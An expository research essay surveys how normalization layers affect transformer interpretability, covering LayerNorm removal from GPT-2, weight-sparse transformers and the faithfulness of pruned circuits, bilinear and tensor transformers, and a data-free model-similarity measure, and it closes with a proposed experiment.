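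Newer models also have features that GPT-2 lacks. The longest vector that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B was about 75 times the average length, while the vector for GPT-2 Medium's first token is less than ten times the typical length. No single constant would suit both the longest and the typical vectors in Llama, so fine-tuning would first have to remove the massive activations. The attention sinks in Llama 3 8B depend on those activations, so they would have to form in some other way. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also have more normalizations to remove.

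Training data may also be a problem. GPT-2 XL failed on tokens that were missing from its fine-tuning text, and the developers of Llama and Qwen have not released their training data. Pythia would be a better next test because its training data is public, so a researcher could fine-tune it on the same mixture of prose and code it was trained on.

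## Models built to be easier to analyse

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 simplifies a model that was not designed for analysis. Other researchers choose an architecture that is easier to analyse from the start, even if it makes training less efficient. Most of them keep a normalization layer, and their main change is usually to something else, such as the number of zero weights or the choice of non-linear functions.

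### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI models in which most weights are exactly zero. Each hidden unit therefore connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 coordinates and are trained on Python code. After every optimizer step, the training program sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. It starts with dense matrices and gradually reduces the number of entries it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations at many points.

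To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. They pruned the model by learning an on/off mask over "nodes", which are individual hidden units, coordinates of queries, keys and values, and coordinates that a sublayer reads or writes. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data. Pruning stops at a task loss of 0.15, or roughly 86 percent probability on the right token. Circuit size is the number of edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

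Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One hidden unit in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, which lets it copy the type of mark to the end of the string.

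In a circuit for nested lists, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model get the nesting depth wrong. The unpruned model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of a model's weights to zero shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduces both circuit size and loss. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

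### Why RMSNorm suits sparse weights

The sparse models follow GPT-2's design but replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Gao and colleagues give two reasons, the first being that zero should have a special meaning in the residual stream. If the stream holds (4, 0, 0, 0), RMSNorm turns it into (2, 0, 0, 0), so the zeros stay zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and produces about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so a sublayer that reads only the second coordinate would receive a nonzero value that no component wrote there.

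The second reason is that RMSNorm's gain can be folded into the next weight matrix without making it less sparse. Folding it in multiplies each row by one number, so every zero stays zero. Folding in LayerNorm's mean subtraction would subtract each column's average from all its entries, so a column with a single nonzero weight would become dense.

These reasons favor RMSNorm over LayerNorm but don't explain why the model should normalize at all. The team tested many other choices, including head size, position information, learned attention sinks and the optimizer's settings, but the ablations they list do not vary the normalization. The circuit diagrams leave out the connections that run through RMSNorm's divisor, because only a nonzero weight counts as an edge.

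Sparse weights also make the coordinate axes matter. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's output unchanged but fill in the zeros in the weights. The stream's kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser. In ordinary models, high kurtosis often indicates outliers that carry little readable content, but here it fits the aim of giving each coordinate a narrow function.

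Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' streams. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" coordinate in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The bridges connect the streams before normalization, while the nodes come after it, so the team had to correct each change for the typical difference in scale.

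### Readable circuits that may be unfaithful

A small, readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. A 2026 replication trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only some did on the third. The replication then found several reasons to distrust the pruning method.

One test used pruning to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. In sentences where the next word should be "he" or "she", the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There was no reason for the model to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

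The circuit for the real task had the wrong attention pattern. In the full model, the head attended strongly to the name, but pruning had removed all the query and key nodes from the circuit, so its head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names.

Some circuits also failed on new prompts. In one task, the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The author pruned using only sentences in which the two had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person worked equally well. When both had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave it almost zero probability.

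Unlike the original study, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values. This gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author suspects that averages would have been more faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against pruning for size alone than against sparse training. They also don't undermine the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in the complete model.

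### How normalization helps pruning cheat

An appendix to the replication traces part of the problem to the final normalization. Deleting nodes reduces the residual stream's norm, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Suppose the full model's final stream is (2, 6, 6, 6) and the correct token's logit is the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The root mean square is about 5.3, so the logit is 0.38. If pruning leaves only a quarter of the first coordinate, the stream is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), its root mean square is 0.25, and the logit rises to 2. The circuit therefore scores better than the full model even though it writes only a quarter as much in the correct token's direction.

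To prevent this, the author recorded every divisor in the full model and reused it in the pruned one. With the divisors frozen, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Recomputing the divisors had given the circuit help that the original components never received.

However, frozen scales did not make the circuits reliably faithful. On the "him" or "her" task, they improved generalization to same-gender sentences in a model with 3,072 coordinates and worsened it in one with 1,024. Each model used a single group of pruning settings, so the difference may be due to chance.

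A model without normalization would not have this loophole, though it might have a similar one. After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a new scale and offset to the logits because their circuits were often badly calibrated, and this step can also enlarge a weak signal. It is unknown how much of the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense circuits would remain if the scales were frozen in both.

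### A layer as a table of interactions

A different approach keeps the weights dense and changes the non-linear functions. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed building MLPs from products of linear functions. With $x$ written as a column, a bilinear MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$$

This is Llama's SwiGLU design with the SiLU function removed. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Multiplying out the brackets gives, for output coordinate $k$,

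$$\text{MLP}(x)_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_h D_{kh}L_{hi}R_{hj}$$

The numbers $B_{kij}$ form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. Each entry gives how strongly one pair of inputs affects one output. The table depends only on the weights and describes the layer exactly. An ordinary MLP has no such table, because the effect of one input depends on which hidden units the other inputs have switched on.

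Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this to read circuits from weights. For any output direction, the table reduces to a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ and eigenvectors $v_m$, and the output is

$$\sum_m \lambda_m\,(v_m\cdot x)^2$$

If a few eigenvalues dominate, a few input directions explain most of the output. The same kind of matrix explains how an MLP in Llama 2 7B creates its spike. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, one feature detects phrases such as "not good". It has one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one. A word with negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancel unless a negation such as "not" is also present. The approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.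 The features came from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis did not use weights alone.

Bilinear MLPs perform nearly as well as SwiGLU MLPs. In a six-layer model, SwiGLU needed 6 percent fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss as the bilinear version. With equal training time, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.336 for SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a trained 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing the SiLU function during fine-tuning. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than a control model's.

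Their story model keeps the usual normalization before every sublayer, which barely affects the analysis of a single layer. Without biases, dividing the input by $\sigma$ divides every product $x_ix_j$ by $\sigma^2$, so the interactions keep their relative strengths. The table therefore still describes the layer, up to one scale factor per token.

### What a division does to a whole-model tensor

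RMSNorm makes it harder to analyse several bilinear layers together. A bilinear layer is a polynomial, and a polynomial of a polynomial is another polynomial, so a stack of such layers can be written as one large tensor that depends only on the weights. RMSNorm divides by the square root of a sum of squares, which no polynomial can reproduce. An analyst could record the divisors and include them in the tensor, but would then have a different tensor for every text.

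*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which represents a whole transformer, including its normalization, as one tensor that depends on the input. For a text of 512 tokens in a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, the full tensor would have about 155 billion entries and would describe the model's behaviour only on that text.

For bilinear MLPs without biases, there is a way to postpone the division. Let $B(x)$ stand for the MLP, with the gain folded in, and let $r$ be the root mean square of the stream. Then

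$$x + B\!\left(\frac{x}{r}\right) = \frac{r^2x + B(x)}{r^2}, \qquad r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2$$

The MLP squares the divisor, which removes the square root. The numerator is a polynomial, and the denominator is one number shared by all coordinates. The same step works at the next MLP, and the final normalization cancels the shared number. The direction of the final stream is therefore a polynomial whose coefficients depend only on the weights, although its degree can triple with each MLP instead of doubling.

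Attention makes this harder because each token has its own divisor and a head sums values from many tokens, so the divisors no longer form one shared factor. In the bilinear attention used in these models, each value's term also contains an odd power of its token's divisor, so a square root remains.

### Tensor transformers at 500 million parameters

A tensor transformer combines bilinear MLPs with bilinear attention, which has no softmax. Bilinear attention computes two scores for each pair of tokens from two sets of queries and keys, and uses their product as the attention weight.

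Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, combining SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with ordinary or bilinear attention, and measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The full tensor version needed about 4 percent more batches than the standard one.

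That figure is only approximate. Models with bilinear attention had about 10 percent more parameters. The comparison also treats each training step as equally fast, though ordinary attention ran much faster thanks to optimized software. On the other hand, the training settings came from a project that tuned them for softmax attention, and bilinear attention could need less compute on very long texts. Riggs estimates the true difference at between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better. In earlier runs near the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to the borrowed settings.

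Riggs told a reader that these runs kept RMSNorm and also normalized queries and keys. Riggs considers RMSNorm compatible with a tensor description but says that the normalization of queries and keys is not, so a small part of each model falls outside that description. The 4 percent penalty therefore reflects replacing SwiGLU and softmax, and does not include any penalty from training without normalization.

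A follow-up in September 2026 conservatively estimated that tensor transformers are 90 percent as efficient as ordinary ones. It also warned that removing normalization by fine-tuning, as researchers have done with GPT-2, might not work in models with SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs. In GPT-2, an MLP's output grows roughly in proportion to its input when the input is large. In a bilinear MLP, an input 10 times as large produces an output 100 times as large, and a second such layer could make it 10,000 times as large. Normalization prevents this growth, so these models may depend on it more than GPT-2 does.

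The follow-up reports that its author had not yet managed to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, and found small language tasks hard to reverse engineer despite the extra mathematical tools.

### Comparing two models without any data

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the similarity of two models as the cosine of the angle between their whole-model weight tensors, after removing differences that don't affect the output. A similarity of 1 means that the models compute the same function up to a positive constant factor. The similarity is calculated layer by layer, without writing out the full tensors.

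They tested tensor similarity on a small classifier of house-number images that had learned a hidden rule that any image with a small black diamond is a 9. The model followed the rule 96 percent of the time but still scored 81 percent on ordinary test images. They measured how sharply each method separated versions of the model from before and after it learned the rule. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a difference of 0.09, while tensor similarity gave 0.24, and 0.43 for the part of the tensor that determines the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an analyst would have to know about the diamond first.

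Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues left normalization layers out of the image model to make it easier to analyse. Their language model is a two-layer, attention-only model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 4 billion tokens. Its only normalization layer is unusual. Just before the unembedding, it divides every token's vector by a single number computed from the first token's vector. The team chose this form to keep the rest of the model bilinear.

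This compromise works well for attribution because the first token cannot attend to later ones, so nothing a component writes at a later position can change the divisor. Freezing the scale is therefore exact for every component at those positions, and direct logit attribution has no error there. But the team didn't compare the model with one that uses ordinary RMSNorm, so the effect on capability is unknown. A divisor from the first token also cannot shrink an unusually long vector later in the text, which may be tolerable with two layers but risky with many.

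### Small models without normalization

Elhage and colleagues developed their 2021 framework on simplified transformers that had only attention layers, and at most two of them. If one ignores normalization and treats the attention weights as known, a one-layer model is a product of three linear maps. Multiplying these out gives a sum of separate paths from input token to output token. The direct path captures which token tends to follow the current one, and each attention head adds the influence of earlier tokens. In two-layer models, they found "induction heads", which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

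Elhage and colleagues apparently trained their models with layer normalization and omitted it only from their equations. They say that they ignore it to keep the algebra simple, and a footnote mentions the normalization at the start of each layer. A better example of a model trained without LayerNorm is Noa Nabeshima's small language model from 2024, which was built for interpretability research.

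Findings about mechanisms carry over to other models better than exact decompositions do. A researcher who finds an induction head in a small model can look for one in a larger model and test it with activation patching, whatever normalization the larger model uses. But the exact sum over paths does not hold in a normalized model, and researchers cannot use a model without normalization to learn how confidence neurons work.

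The success of small models is also weak evidence that larger ones could train without normalization. A vector with a large norm has little opportunity to grow further in only two layers, and a narrow dataset contains few unusual inputs. A dataset of simple stories might never include the kind of rare token that made GPT-2 XL fail after its LayerNorm was removed.

### An experiment that would isolate normalization

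None of these projects varied normalization while holding everything else fixed. The eigenvector analysis of bilinear MLPs works in normalized models, so its benefits come from bilinearity. The sparse models are also normalized, so their smaller circuits probably come from sparsity, although frozen scales could change the size of the effect. Tensor similarity needs bilinear layers and also benefits when normalization doesn't interfere, but nobody has measured how much less accurate it would be with ordinary RMSNorm.

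A useful experiment would train dense and weight-sparse models on the same data, with one version of each using RMSNorm and another replacing its divisor with a fixed constant. If training fails with the constant, the researchers could start with RMSNorm and remove it gradually. Dynamic Tanh would be a natural third option because it maps zero to zero, which suits sparse weights.

The researchers would compare models with equal loss. They would prune the normalized models with their normalization scales frozen, fit no new scale to the logits, and measure each circuit's size and its accuracy on kinds of prompts not used in pruning. If removing the divisor made circuits smaller or more faithful in both dense and sparse models, the improvement would be due to that change alone. If it helped only the sparse models, the benefit would depend on combining it with sparse weights. The same design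 would work with SwiGLU and bilinear MLPs in place of dense and sparse weights. The researchers would then test how well an interaction between two layers, calculated from the weights alone, predicts the effect of activation patching.
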